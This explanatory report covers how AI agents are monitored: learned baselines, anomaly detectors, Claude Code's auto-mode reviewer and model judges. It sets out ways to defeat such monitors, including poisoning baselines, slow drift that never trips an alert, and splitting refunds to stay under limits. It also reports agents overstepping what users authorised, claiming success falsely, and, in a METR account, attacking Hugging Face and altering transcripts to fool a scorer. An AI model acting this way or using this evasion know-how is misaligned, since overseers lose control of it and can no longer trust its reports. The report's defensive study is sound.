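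| Proposed action | Can the shop undo it? | Slightly unusual | Very unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply for an employee to send | Yes | Log | Log, and mark the draft for a careful read |
| Refund $38 | Sometimes, with effort | Log | Delay for an hour while someone checks |
| Email customer records to a new outside address | No | Ask a person first | Block, and suspend the agent |

A slightly unusual email containing customer records gets a stricter response than a very unusual draft, because the shop can't get the records back once a bad email is sent. A false alarm takes a few minutes of an employee's time.

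Delay is often a good compromise for payments because it keeps them reversible for longer. If the shop holds unusual refunds for an hour, most customers will hardly notice, and a reviewer can cancel a bad one before any money moves. This only helps if someone reviews the refund within the hour, and the shop must decide in advance what happens to a held action if nobody does. Releasing a $38 refund is probably fine, but an email with customer records should stay on hold.

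Blocking an action can also cause harm. If the office assistant has cancelled one courier and a detector blocks the booking of another, no one collects the parcel. A safer design would check both steps before the first one runs. Suspending the refund agent halts work on about 100 requests a day, so the shop should know who will take over that work and who may restart the agent.

Salesforce wants its system to eventually act without a person when a session looks "statistically impossible", by ending the session, withdrawing the agent's access or locking it. Speed is a good reason for this, since a person who reads an alert the next day is too late to stop the session. But a large platform produces many extreme scores even when nothing is wrong. If all behaviour were normal and followed a bell curve, about 57 of 1.8 million scores would be more than four standard deviations above the mean.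 Real data on how much agents read probably has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

Combining three baselines helps less than one might expect. If a session had a 1% chance of looking unusual on each baseline, and these chances were independent, one session in a million would look unusual on all three. But a legitimate export of a year's accounts could be unusual for the user, the agent and the organisation at once.

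### Observing, testing, enforcing and expiring

The shop can introduce a learned rule gradually, starting with an observation period in which it collects traces, has someone remove known mistakes, and builds a baseline without sending alerts to staff. Salesforce's 14-day period is a reasonable example, but *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* (2026) notes that no published study has worked out the best length for different agents. In 14 days the refund agent would complete about 1,400 runs, while an agent that prepares monthly accounts might complete none. A minimum number of runs, covering the main kinds of task, would be a better requirement than a number of days.

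The agent still needs protection during this period. The *Anomaly Detection* documentation for NabaOS, an agent system, lists attacks during learning mode among those the detector misses. The shop should therefore enforce the manager's written rules from the first day.

Next, the shop can test the learned rule without enforcing it. The software records which runs the rule would have blocked but lets the agent continue. Suppose that in a month of 3,000 runs the rule would have blocked 60, and a reviewer finds that 54 of them were legitimate. The shop learns that the rule needs work without delaying any refunds. Someone should also check a sample of the runs the rule would have allowed.

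Old cases can speed this up. Before deploying its triage agent, Salesforce ran it on past security cases, and the agent's decisions matched those of human analysts about 95% of the time. But if 5% of those cases were real attacks, a system that dismissed every case would also agree with the analysts 95% of the time, while missing every attack.

Neither kind of test shows how an agent will respond to being blocked. It might give up, ask the customer for help, or split a $600 refund into two of $300 to get around the limit. The shop can find out by enforcing the rule on made-up requests with payments switched off.

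When enforcement begins, the shop could apply the rule to one of its five refund agents and require a person to approve each block. It should decide beforehand when to stop enforcing the rule, for example if it delays more than 1% of legitimate refunds. Salesforce's plan is also gradual. It starts with scoring sessions in overnight batches, moves to scoring them while they run, and adds automatic containment once the system has passed the exercise with planted attacks.

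Finally, a learned rule should have an expiry date, because the evidence behind it gets old. The shop could record which model, tools and instructions produced the traces, and let the rule expire after six months or when any of these changes. Temporary exceptions need an expiry date even more. If the manager raises the alert threshold for record look-ups during a kettle recall, the threshold should automatically return to its old value when the recall ends.

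The effect of expiry should depend on the type of rule. When a learned permission expires, the agent can go back to asking a person. An expired restriction should stay in force until someone has reviewed it, because deleting it would allow whatever it had prevented. An expired detector threshold can return to testing, where it records alerts without blocking actions.

Frequent use should not renew a permission automatically either. A permission for late refunds would then never expire, because the agent issues late refunds every week. The manager has to renew it or let it expire.

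## Supervisory agents that review other agents' actions

The refund agent makes about 400 tool calls a day, too many for the manager to read. Written rules and simple anomaly scores can check every call, but they take little account of what the customer asked for. A supervisory agent uses a language model to compare each proposed action with the customer's request.

### What a reviewer receives and returns

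To judge a refund, the reviewer needs the customer's message, a record of the run so far, the proposed tool call with its arguments, and the relevant policy. An anomaly score helps if it comes with a reason, such as "larger than 99% of past refunds". The reviewer returns a verdict (allow, block or ask a person) and a short explanation.

A reviewer may need more than the policy text to judge an action. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on 60 risky tasks in which they could not see the facts that determined whether an action was allowed. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the tasks. A reviewer that reads only the same conversation lacks the same facts. If the shop allows the office assistant to send addresses to current couriers, the reviewer needs an up-to-date list of couriers.

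*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model trained to make well-calibrated judgements. On one collection of privacy cases, the model reached an AUROC of 0.976 with a list of the secret facts and 0.792 without it. The two figures come from different scoring methods, and the list also determined the correct answers, so the gap probably exaggerates how much such context helps. The model's AUROC also fell by 0.14 on long runs.

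Reviewing an action before it happens can prevent harm, but it delays the agent, and the reviewer can see only the run so far. A later review can use the whole trace, including the result, but by then the money may already have been sent. Some systems fall between the two, such as TrajAD, the trained model by Liu and colleagues, which stops a run after a faulty step and before the next one. In the shop, this could stop the confirmation email but not the refund.

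### One refund through four checks

Suppose a customer bought six lamps for $76 each. She writes, "Two of the lamps arrived broken. I don't want them any more." The agent proposes to refund the whole order, $456.

The written rules allow the refund because it is under $500, within 30 days and to the original card. The statistical detector flags it because few refunds in the log are this large. The detector would give it the same score even if all six lamps had arrived broken.

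The model reviewer compares the refund with the message. "Them" could mean the two broken lamps, worth $152, or all six, so the reviewer holds the payment and asks the manager which the customer meant. The manager writes to the customer, who wants to keep the other four, and the agent refunds $152. Without the reviewer, the manager would have received an alert about a large refund and had to find the ambiguity herself.

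The model reviewer is much slower than the other software. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani found that a call to a model judge took about four seconds, while a small detector took 1.19 milliseconds. Reviewing all four calls in a refund run would add about 16 seconds. The shop could tolerate that delay, but at Salesforce's volume of 1.8 million prompts a day, reviewing each prompt once would take about 2,000 hours of model time daily.

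Running fast checks first saves this time but limits what the reviewer can catch. If a customer reports that one of two lamps is broken and the agent refunds both, the $152 refund looks normal, so it never reaches the reviewer.

### LumiMAS

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors teams of agents using a learned baseline first and then model reviewers. It records execution data, such as running time and the number of tools used, and converts the text the agents' models generate into embeddings.

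LumiMAS then trains autoencoders on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar behaviour more accurately than unfamiliar behaviour, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score. LumiMAS has one autoencoder for execution data, one for embeddings, and a third that combines the compressed versions of both.

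If the score is above a threshold, a model reviewer reads the log and chooses a category: harmless, bias, hallucination (made-up content) or one of three kinds of attack. A second reviewer identifies the agent that introduced the problem and explains how it spread.

The researchers tested seven kinds of failure, each with 100 good and 100 bad runs. On average, the combined detector was right about 75% of the time and took 0.057 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest model judge. But when an attacker had planted false information in a database, the detector was right only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a judge that read each agent's input and output was right 80% of the time. The false information changed what the text meant more than how the agents ran, and a model reviewer should help most with failures of this kind.

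Adding the reviewer after the detector reduced false alarms but also removed some true ones. The table shows the combined detector's results, averaged over the seven failures. The last column is calculated for a system in which 1% of runs are bad.

| System | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Precision if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 76.3% | 27.9% | 2.7% |
| Detector, then reviewer | 67.6% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

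Recall fell from 90% to 75% for one kind of attack, though Solomon and colleagues call the loss of recall slight. Adding the reviewer also raised the time to about ten seconds and used about 27,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

Three experts who were shown the correct type of failure rated the explanations 7.3 out of 10. An employee handling a real alert wouldn't have that information, and the reviewing agent often labelled attacks as hallucinations. The employee might then correct the agent's instructions when the real problem was a planted document.

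LumiMAS also shows that a new tool can make a baseline less reliable. Giving travel-planning agents a weather tool raised the detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 89%, while rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%.

### The reviewer in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode in which a model reviews tool calls against the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design.

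Fixed rules first allow calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Most other calls go to a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the call, the second stage reasons through the same input before deciding. A blocked call goes back to the agent with an explanation so the agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

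The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the request. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be hard to reverse.

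| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of agents overstepping: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

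*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used tasks with a clear aim but an unclear scope. It found a much higher miss rate, partly because agents made risky changes through file edits that the classifier never checked. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the 81% figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

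### Reviewing a whole sequence

Reviewing one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole action sequences and restored limited access.

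According to OpenAI, each step an agent takes can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. Suppose a shop's AI office assistant exports customer addresses to a folder, makes the folder readable by anyone with the link, and emails the link to a courier. The shop may allow each of these actions for some purpose, but together they expose every customer's address. A reviewer therefore has to consider what the whole sequence will lead to.

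*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a similar problem with permissions. Access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders are dangerous in combination. A reviewer that receives only the request for the third permission can't tell that the agent already has the other two.

### Why human clicks are a weak check

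Instead of using model reviewers, an organization could ask a person to approve every risky call. Claude Code used to do this by default, and users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Human reviewers can approve dangerous actions, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that almost every action was fine. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

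The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison. Still, the fall within sessions suggests that repeated prompts tire people. Parkinson and colleagues also expect users to approve broad permissions so they can get on with their work.

People object more often when the decision is larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. The shop would probably get better decisions from its manager by sending her five specific questions a day than 400 prompts.

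Automated review also lets the agent work longer without interruption. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports nine times as much work between interruptions as under the old default. That saves time but gives people fewer chances to notice that a task has gone wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### Evidence that model judges can be poor

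Other tests of model judges are much less encouraging. Advani tested whether five models could detect false successes, in which an agent claims to have done something it hasn't. Each model judged whether the agent had completed its task in simulated customer-service runs from tau2-bench. The highest AUROC was 0.640, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed, which is above the 0.433 that Naagarajan and Streif found for their judge. The same model scored 0.632 with the full task specification.

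The judges rated runs with confident endings, such as "your refund has been processed", as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, an agent that reported a declined payment might therefore be rated lower than one that falsely claimed to have paid.

In a second collection, AppWorld, the agents wrote no closing messages, but the best judge still scored only 0.54. Here the judges mistook long sequences of calls for success, even when the calls had changed nothing. A small detector trained on labelled runs scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld.

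The comparison at a 10% flag rate, where the detector found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%, exaggerates the judge's weakness. About 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, but the judge's precision and recall imply that about 45% of its test runs were. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so comparing the judge's 0.64 with the detector's 0.83 is fairer.

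The detector also needed labelled examples. Its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Advani's judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

Judging compliance with a policy is also difficult. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automated judgements on tau2-bench with human labels. Weighted agreement ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that an evaluator would get by calling every run compliant. Giving the strongest judge the policy document lowered its agreement to 0.460. The human annotators agreed with each other only 65% to 74% of the time, so unclear policies were part of the problem. The study recommends turning policy clauses into conditions that software can check against events in the trace, and keeping those that need interpretation separate.

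Training a judge to find violations seems to help. In *CompliBench* (2026), a small model trained this way outperformed GPT-5, a much larger general model. Its accuracy on whole airline conversations was the highest of any model tested, but still only 51.5%. General models were especially weak at spotting violations. Rules learned from normal runs can also help, as they did in TraceAegis.

These findings are compatible with the better results for Claude Code. Its classifier has a narrower task, deciding whether the user authorised a command, and its input usually includes both the request and the command. Detecting a false success or an unmet policy requirement may depend on information that the judge lacks or overlooks.

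### How errors combine

Suppose a detector passes 90% of bad runs to a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 90% of those. Together they catch

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%

Claude Code's two stages work in much the same way. The first catches 93.4% of overstepping and the two together catch 83%, so the second must catch about 89% of the overstepping cases it receives. Adding more stages of this kind can remove false alarms but can't catch a bad run that an earlier stage let through.

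Reviewers can also work in parallel. Both examine every run, and the shop stops a run if either objects. If each misses 10% of bad runs and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if the misses have a correlation of ρ and each reviewer has a miss rate of m, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. That is more than five times the 1% expected if the reviewers' misses were independent, but still below the 10% missed by one reviewer alone. Parallel review also tends to produce more false alarms, because either reviewer can raise one.

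In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If both had to approve every command, the miss rate would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%. A second reviewer has to be reasonably accurate as well as make different mistakes from the first. The correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09, but the testers caught too few dangerous commands to be much use.

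Two copies of the same model with the same instructions will probably miss many of the same cases. Using models from different developers should reduce this overlap, but perhaps not enough. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In 30 sampled runs from one benchmark, people found five violations, and the committee found one of them. Five cases are too few to separate shared errors from each model's own weakness, but a company shouldn't assume that models from different developers make independent errors.

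A different kind of detector may add more. Advani found a correlation of 0.41 between the scores of the small detector and the best judge. A weighted combination of the two raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, a modest gain for a check that takes four seconds.

### Untrusted text in the reviewer's input

A reviewer has to read text that the agent or other people can influence. For example, a customer might write that the manager has already approved a refund, and the agent might repeat this in its explanation. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence its classifier's decision, and removes tool results because they often contain hostile instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at detecting overstepping.

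Removing text also removes evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search result or made it up. The refund reviewer has another problem, because the customer's message contains the request but may also contain false claims. The shop's software could supply the price and delivery date from the order system, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the customer for them.

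When the refund agent delegates a payment to the billing agent, a reviewer that sees only the billing agent's conversation may mistake the refund agent's instruction for a user's. Claude Code therefore checks work when one agent hands it to another and again when the results come back.

Parkinson and colleagues treat any model-based adviser as possibly compromised and leave enforcement to separate software. In the shop, the reviewer could stop a $450 refund, but its approval should not allow a refund above the $500 limit.

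### Who audits the reviewer

People need to check a supervisory agent's verdicts, because its count of violations may mostly reflect its errors. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. A model judge flagged violations in 77% of the cases they agreed on, while people found them in roughly one in five. Only about 24% of the judge's flags were correct, so a company relying on it would have greatly overestimated how common violations were.

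In the shop's case, someone other than the reviewer's developer should label a sample of both approved and blocked actions, preferably without knowing the reviewer's verdicts. The shop should also save each verdict with the reviewer's input and model version, so an auditor can reconstruct what information the reviewer had.

Outsiders can test cases the developer hasn't tuned the system to pass. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on Claude Code's reviewer. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code store was public. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

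Some tests reveal little about the reviewer even when the results look excellent. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, found that none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. An audit needs cases that the agent would get wrong without a reviewer, such as refunds with an ambiguous "them".

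## How learned baselines go wrong or are manipulated

The shop can audit a reviewer using cases with known answers. A baseline is harder to audit because it changes each time the shop relearns it, and each new version depends on what earlier versions let through. Even if the agent's model never changes, misconduct during the learning period, slow drift, the detector's own decisions or deliberate manipulation can spoil the baseline.

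### Misconduct in the learning period

Suppose the shop uses 1,400 runs logged over 14 days to learn how many customer records a run normally reads. It sets the threshold so that at most 1% of those runs, or 14, exceed it. But during those 14 days, somebody with a stolen password was already using the agent to copy customer data, 900 records at a time. If this happened in seven of the runs, the threshold stays close to the normal one to three records, and the detector will flag the next theft. If it happened in 28 runs, the threshold becomes 900 and the thefts can continue undetected.

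Excess access during the learning period also distorts mined rules. If the office assistant had payroll access for a one-week audit then, a policy miner may make that access permanent.

The usual remedy is a trusted learning period, a stretch of the log that someone has checked before the detector learns from it. Software can first apply the manager's written rules, which removes the late refunds without anyone reading them. A person can then read a random sample of the rest. If 2% of the runs are bad, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At $5 a review, the sample costs $750, compared with $7,000 for all 1,400 runs. However, finding one bad run doesn't remove the other 27, so the shop would still have to search for similar runs or choose another period.

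The shop could also build the baseline from made-up requests, so that it controls everything the agent reads. But these requests tend to be tidier than real ones, so the baseline will probably flag a lot of ordinary work.

An agent that behaves well during the learning period may still be compromised. *DriftGuard* (2026) reviews attacks on agents' long-term memory, some of which plant memories that stay dormant until a sensitive topic comes up or a later session begins. An agent with such a memory could behave perfectly throughout a 14-day learning period. The baseline would still be useful, because the later misbehaviour would probably depart from it.

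### A slow rise that never triggers an alert

Suppose the refund agent reads 100 customer records a day, and the number then rises by 3 each day. The detector keeps a moving average that gives each new day a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9. It alerts when a day's reads exceed the average through the previous day by more than 30.

Each day the average closes a tenth of the gap between itself and the agent's reads, and the reads then rise by another 3. So

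next gap = 0.9 × gap + 3

The gap starts at 3 and grows towards the value L at which it would stop changing. With daily growth d and weight w,

L = (1 − w)L + d, which gives L = d ÷ w

Here L is 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30. The gap on day t is 30 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ), which approaches 30 without exceeding it, so the detector never fires.

| Day | Reads | Moving average before that day | Reads above the moving average | Reads above a fixed baseline of 100 |
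|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 10 | 130 | 110.5 | 19.5 | 30 |
| 11 | 133 | 112.4 | 20.6 | 33 |
| 50 | 250 | 220.2 | 29.8 | 150 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 970.0 | just under 30 | 900 |

With the same margin of 30, a detector with a fixed baseline of 100 would raise an alert on day 11. The moving-average baseline lets the agent reach ten times its original level without an alert.

A lower weight helps somewhat. With a weight of 0.05, the limiting gap is 60, and the alert comes on day 14. But the detector then takes longer to adapt to legitimate changes. If a large new customer permanently raises the daily reads by 50, the detector alerts for five days with a weight of 0.1 and for ten days with a weight of 0.05. A fixed baseline would alert every day until somebody approved a new one.

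*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests measuring drift against a trusted "golden" reference, taken from training data or from examples that people have checked. The shop could keep such a reference and still let the moving average adapt within limits. If the average cannot rise above 120 without the manager's approval, the alert in the example comes on day 17. She would still have to look into some harmless growth, but far less often than with a fixed baseline.

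A better feature, such as the number of records read per request, can also reduce false alarms. The agent should still read about one record per request as sales grow, so growth can't explain why it would read 1,000 records for 100 requests.

### How the detector changes its own data

When a system blocks an action, the action may disappear from the log of completed work. Suppose the office assistant wrongly loses permission to email couriers. Next month's log contains no emails to couriers, so a tool that removes unused permissions has no evidence for restoring this one. If the log includes refused requests, the mistake is still visible, at least until the assistant stops trying to send those emails.

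An anomaly detector can become stricter in the same way. Suppose it flags the 1% of good runs with the highest scores, and each month the shop relearns the baseline from the runs the detector didn't flag. Each new threshold is set to flag the top 1% of the remaining runs, so it is lower than the last. If the customers' requests stay the same, the detector flags 1 − 0.99ᵏ of good runs in month k, which is 2.0% in the second month and 11.4% in the twelfth.

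The shop should therefore put flagged runs back into the learning data if a reviewer finds them good. This takes reviewers' time, and their mistakes become part of the baseline. The testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands, so a detector that learned from their clicks would have counted the missed commands as approved behaviour. Someone could also mislead the system on purpose. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* warns that an attacker who falsifies user feedback can gradually steer the behaviour of a system that keeps learning from it.

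Agents can adapt to the detector too. Suppose the manager is choosing between two sets of instructions for the refund agent. One produces 20 alerts a month, mostly for legitimate large refunds. The other produces three, because the agent splits a $400 refund into four payments of $100. If the manager picks the version with fewer alerts, she unintentionally selects for behaviour that avoids the detector. Training an agent to keep its anomaly score low could have the same effect on a larger scale.

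It would be safer to compare the versions on the shop's fixed set of made-up requests, and to keep at least one check out of both training and selection. But then the shop can't use that check to improve the agent, even if it is the best one available. The check also becomes a little less independent each time the manager uses its results to choose a version.

### Deliberate poisoning

Poisoning means deliberately shaping the data from which a baseline is learned. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that learned normal traffic on Abilene, a US backbone network, in order to spot floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. The simulated attacker added harmless extra traffic while the detector was learning, which made large swings look normal.

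When the extra traffic raised the average load by 10%, the detector missed 38% of later attacks, about ten times as many as before. This attacker knew everything about the network, including its future traffic. The researchers call this unrealistic and included the case to find the limits of the method. Attackers with less information succeeded less often, but still often enough to be a concern.

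*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) also reports tests of a slower attack spread over several weeks. Each week, the operators remove the anomalies the detector has found, then retrain it on the remaining data. Any anomalies it missed stay in that data, so it tolerates slightly more the following week. Faster versions of this attack sharply increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks, while slower versions took many weeks but were harder to notice.

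Rubinstein and colleagues had to test the slow attack on artificial traffic because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They point out that a learning system can't easily tell harmless drift from poisoning. The shop has the same difficulty with the agent that reads 3 more records each day.

#### Medians instead of means

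The defence uses robust statistics, which a small amount of bad data can't change much. For example, nine days with 100 reads and one day with 10,000 have a mean of 1,090 but a median of 100. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the share of the data an adversary must control to change the result arbitrarily. One extreme value in a large dataset is enough to do this to a mean, while a median takes half the data. The robust and original detectors performed similarly without poisoning. When poisoning added 10% extra traffic, the robust detector did only slightly worse, while the original did much worse.

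A median also doesn't reflect legitimate behaviour that is rare. If an agent reads 900 records on the last day of each month, its median stays at 100 and the detector flags every month-end. A median can also miss slow drift. If reads grow by 3 a day, the median of the previous 19 days is the figure from ten days earlier. That is exactly 30 reads below today's figure, so the shop's detector would still never fire.

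#### How the attacker's share limits the damage

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved limits on what poisoning can achieve against a simple detector. It calculates the centre of past observations and flags any new one that is more than a radius r away. In one version, it updates the centre after each accepted observation:

new centre = old centre + (observation − old centre) ÷ n

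This is the shop's moving average with a weight of 1/n, so a weight of 0.1 means n = 10. The margin of 30 reads is the radius, r. If an attacker supplies every observation, each one can move the centre by at most r/n, which is 3 reads a day. The slow rise in the refund agent's reads therefore matches the fastest rate at which an attacker could keep moving this detector's centre indefinitely.

Poisoned observations shift the centre much less if the detector keeps all its past observations. If it starts with n observations, i poisoned ones can shift the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With n = 100, a shift of three radii takes at least 1,909 poisoned observations, compared with 300 for a detector that keeps n fixed at 100. But a detector that keeps everything also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

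The attacker's power falls sharply if honest data keeps arriving. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the observations, and the honest ones are centred on the original baseline. Once the centre has moved by D radii, poisoned observations push it further out by ν/n radii per step on average, while honest ones pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The centre stops moving, on average, when the two are equal:

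ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives D = ν ÷ (1 − ν)

With a 10% share, the attacker can shift the centre by 0.11 radii on average, or 3.3 reads for the shop, however long the attack lasts. The shift is 7.5 reads with a 20% share and 30 reads with a 50% share.

Kloft and Laskov applied this limit to 20 types of attack on web servers, using real web requests as the normal data. An attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack, to make the detector accept it. For the attack that needed 15.2%, a simulation failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, as the formula predicted. However, all 20 attacks lay less than a fifth of a radius outside the normal range. An attacker would need to supply half the traffic to make the detector accept behaviour a full radius outside.

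The calculation also assumes that the detector keeps learning from honest data. If the centre moves far enough, the detector may start to reject honest observations, which raises the attacker's share of the data it learns from. Kloft and Laskov therefore return the detector to an earlier safe version and pause learning if it flags too many honest observations. With a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, an attacker who supplies 10% of the data can shift the centre by at most 0.12 radii on average, close to the original figure.

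The shop's main concern is whose data goes into each baseline. An attacker who controls one refund agent supplies all the data for that agent's own baseline, so the formula offers no protection. In a baseline shared by five equally busy agents, the same attacker supplies 20% of the data. A customer can also gain influence by flooding the shop with requests. An account that sends 600 of the 3,000 requests in a month supplies 20% of the data. Counting at most three runs per account cuts that share to about 0.1%, but genuine wholesale customers will also count for less and trigger more false alarms, and an attacker may open more accounts.

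#### Other detectors, and agents

These limits don't necessarily apply to more complicated detectors. Nelson reports that attackers who controlled about 1% of the training messages could make a spam filter unusable by causing it to reject legitimate mail. Bhargava (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks against Anomaly Detection Techniques*, reports that 0.01% of the training data was enough for a targeted attack on a detector related to SVDD. The poster gives few details, so its result is only a reason to test such detectors separately.

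*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports more encouraging results for autoencoders, the type of network LumiMAS uses. On artificial signals, one poisoning method worked only for false readings up to a certain size, and the number of poisoned samples it needed rose in proportion to the size of the false reading.

A brief search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that poisoned the baseline of a detector monitoring language-model agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audits several evaluations, including one that tested a detector on new styles of prompt and another that used anomalies from outside sources. Such tests measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar data, but the researchers, not an attacker, choose the data it learns from. The older poisoning results are reasonable evidence that agent baselines are vulnerable, but a company can't use them to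 work out how much poisoning its own detector would withstand.

### When peers deviate together

Comparing an agent with its peers protects against one bad agent among several, but it can fail if most of them misbehave. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the incident, based on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

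OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found and used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate, partly because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

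About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, which is above the 50% at which even a median stops being a reliable baseline. If a detector had compared each agent with the others there, the attackers could have defined what was normal, and the agents that stayed out might have looked unusual. This is an inference from METR's numbers, not a finding about a deployed detector.

The result of a peer comparison depends on which agents count as peers. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and a comparison with the whole group might have exposed the attack. But a large group includes agents with different tasks, so more of them look unusual for harmless reasons. Comparing agents with a fixed reference from before the incident would avoid the problem of a bad majority, as long as the earlier runs were clean. The agents' independence matters more than their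 number, as it does with reviewers built on the same model.

Agents in the incident also tried to satisfy a check instead of the rule behind it. Many of them had been given impossible tasks. They worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the codes properly. They therefore looked for ways to alter or delete the transcripts so that their work would appear legitimate. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. One incident doesn't show that training agents against a detector would produce the same behaviour.

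About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications. A baseline learned from such transcripts would include actions that never happened and omit some that did. If agents can influence their own logs, the operator needs to check those logs against records from outside the agent, such as those from a gateway.

### Controlling updates

The detector can't distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, so the shop needs some control over what the detector learns and when. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate how many false alarms the detector is raising. The shop could use the same delay to remove runs that reviewers have found bad. With a 24-hour delay, the detector adapts a day later, which matters little when sales grow gradually but could cause a day of false alarms during a kettle recall.

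Someone should also approve each update, but a reviewer can easily miss slow drift. When the refund agent's reads rise by 3 a day, each weekly comparison soon shows an increase of about 21. A reviewer who sees only the latest change might approve all 42 weekly updates in 300 days. The shop should therefore also show the reviewer the total change since the last trusted reference.

It can also test every new baseline on a few fixed examples that the detector should still flag, such as a day with 200 reads for the refund agent. After 33 days of updates, the moving average reaches 172.8, so the detector would no longer flag such a day and the test would fail. These examples need updating too, because 200 reads might be normal after the shop doubles its sales.

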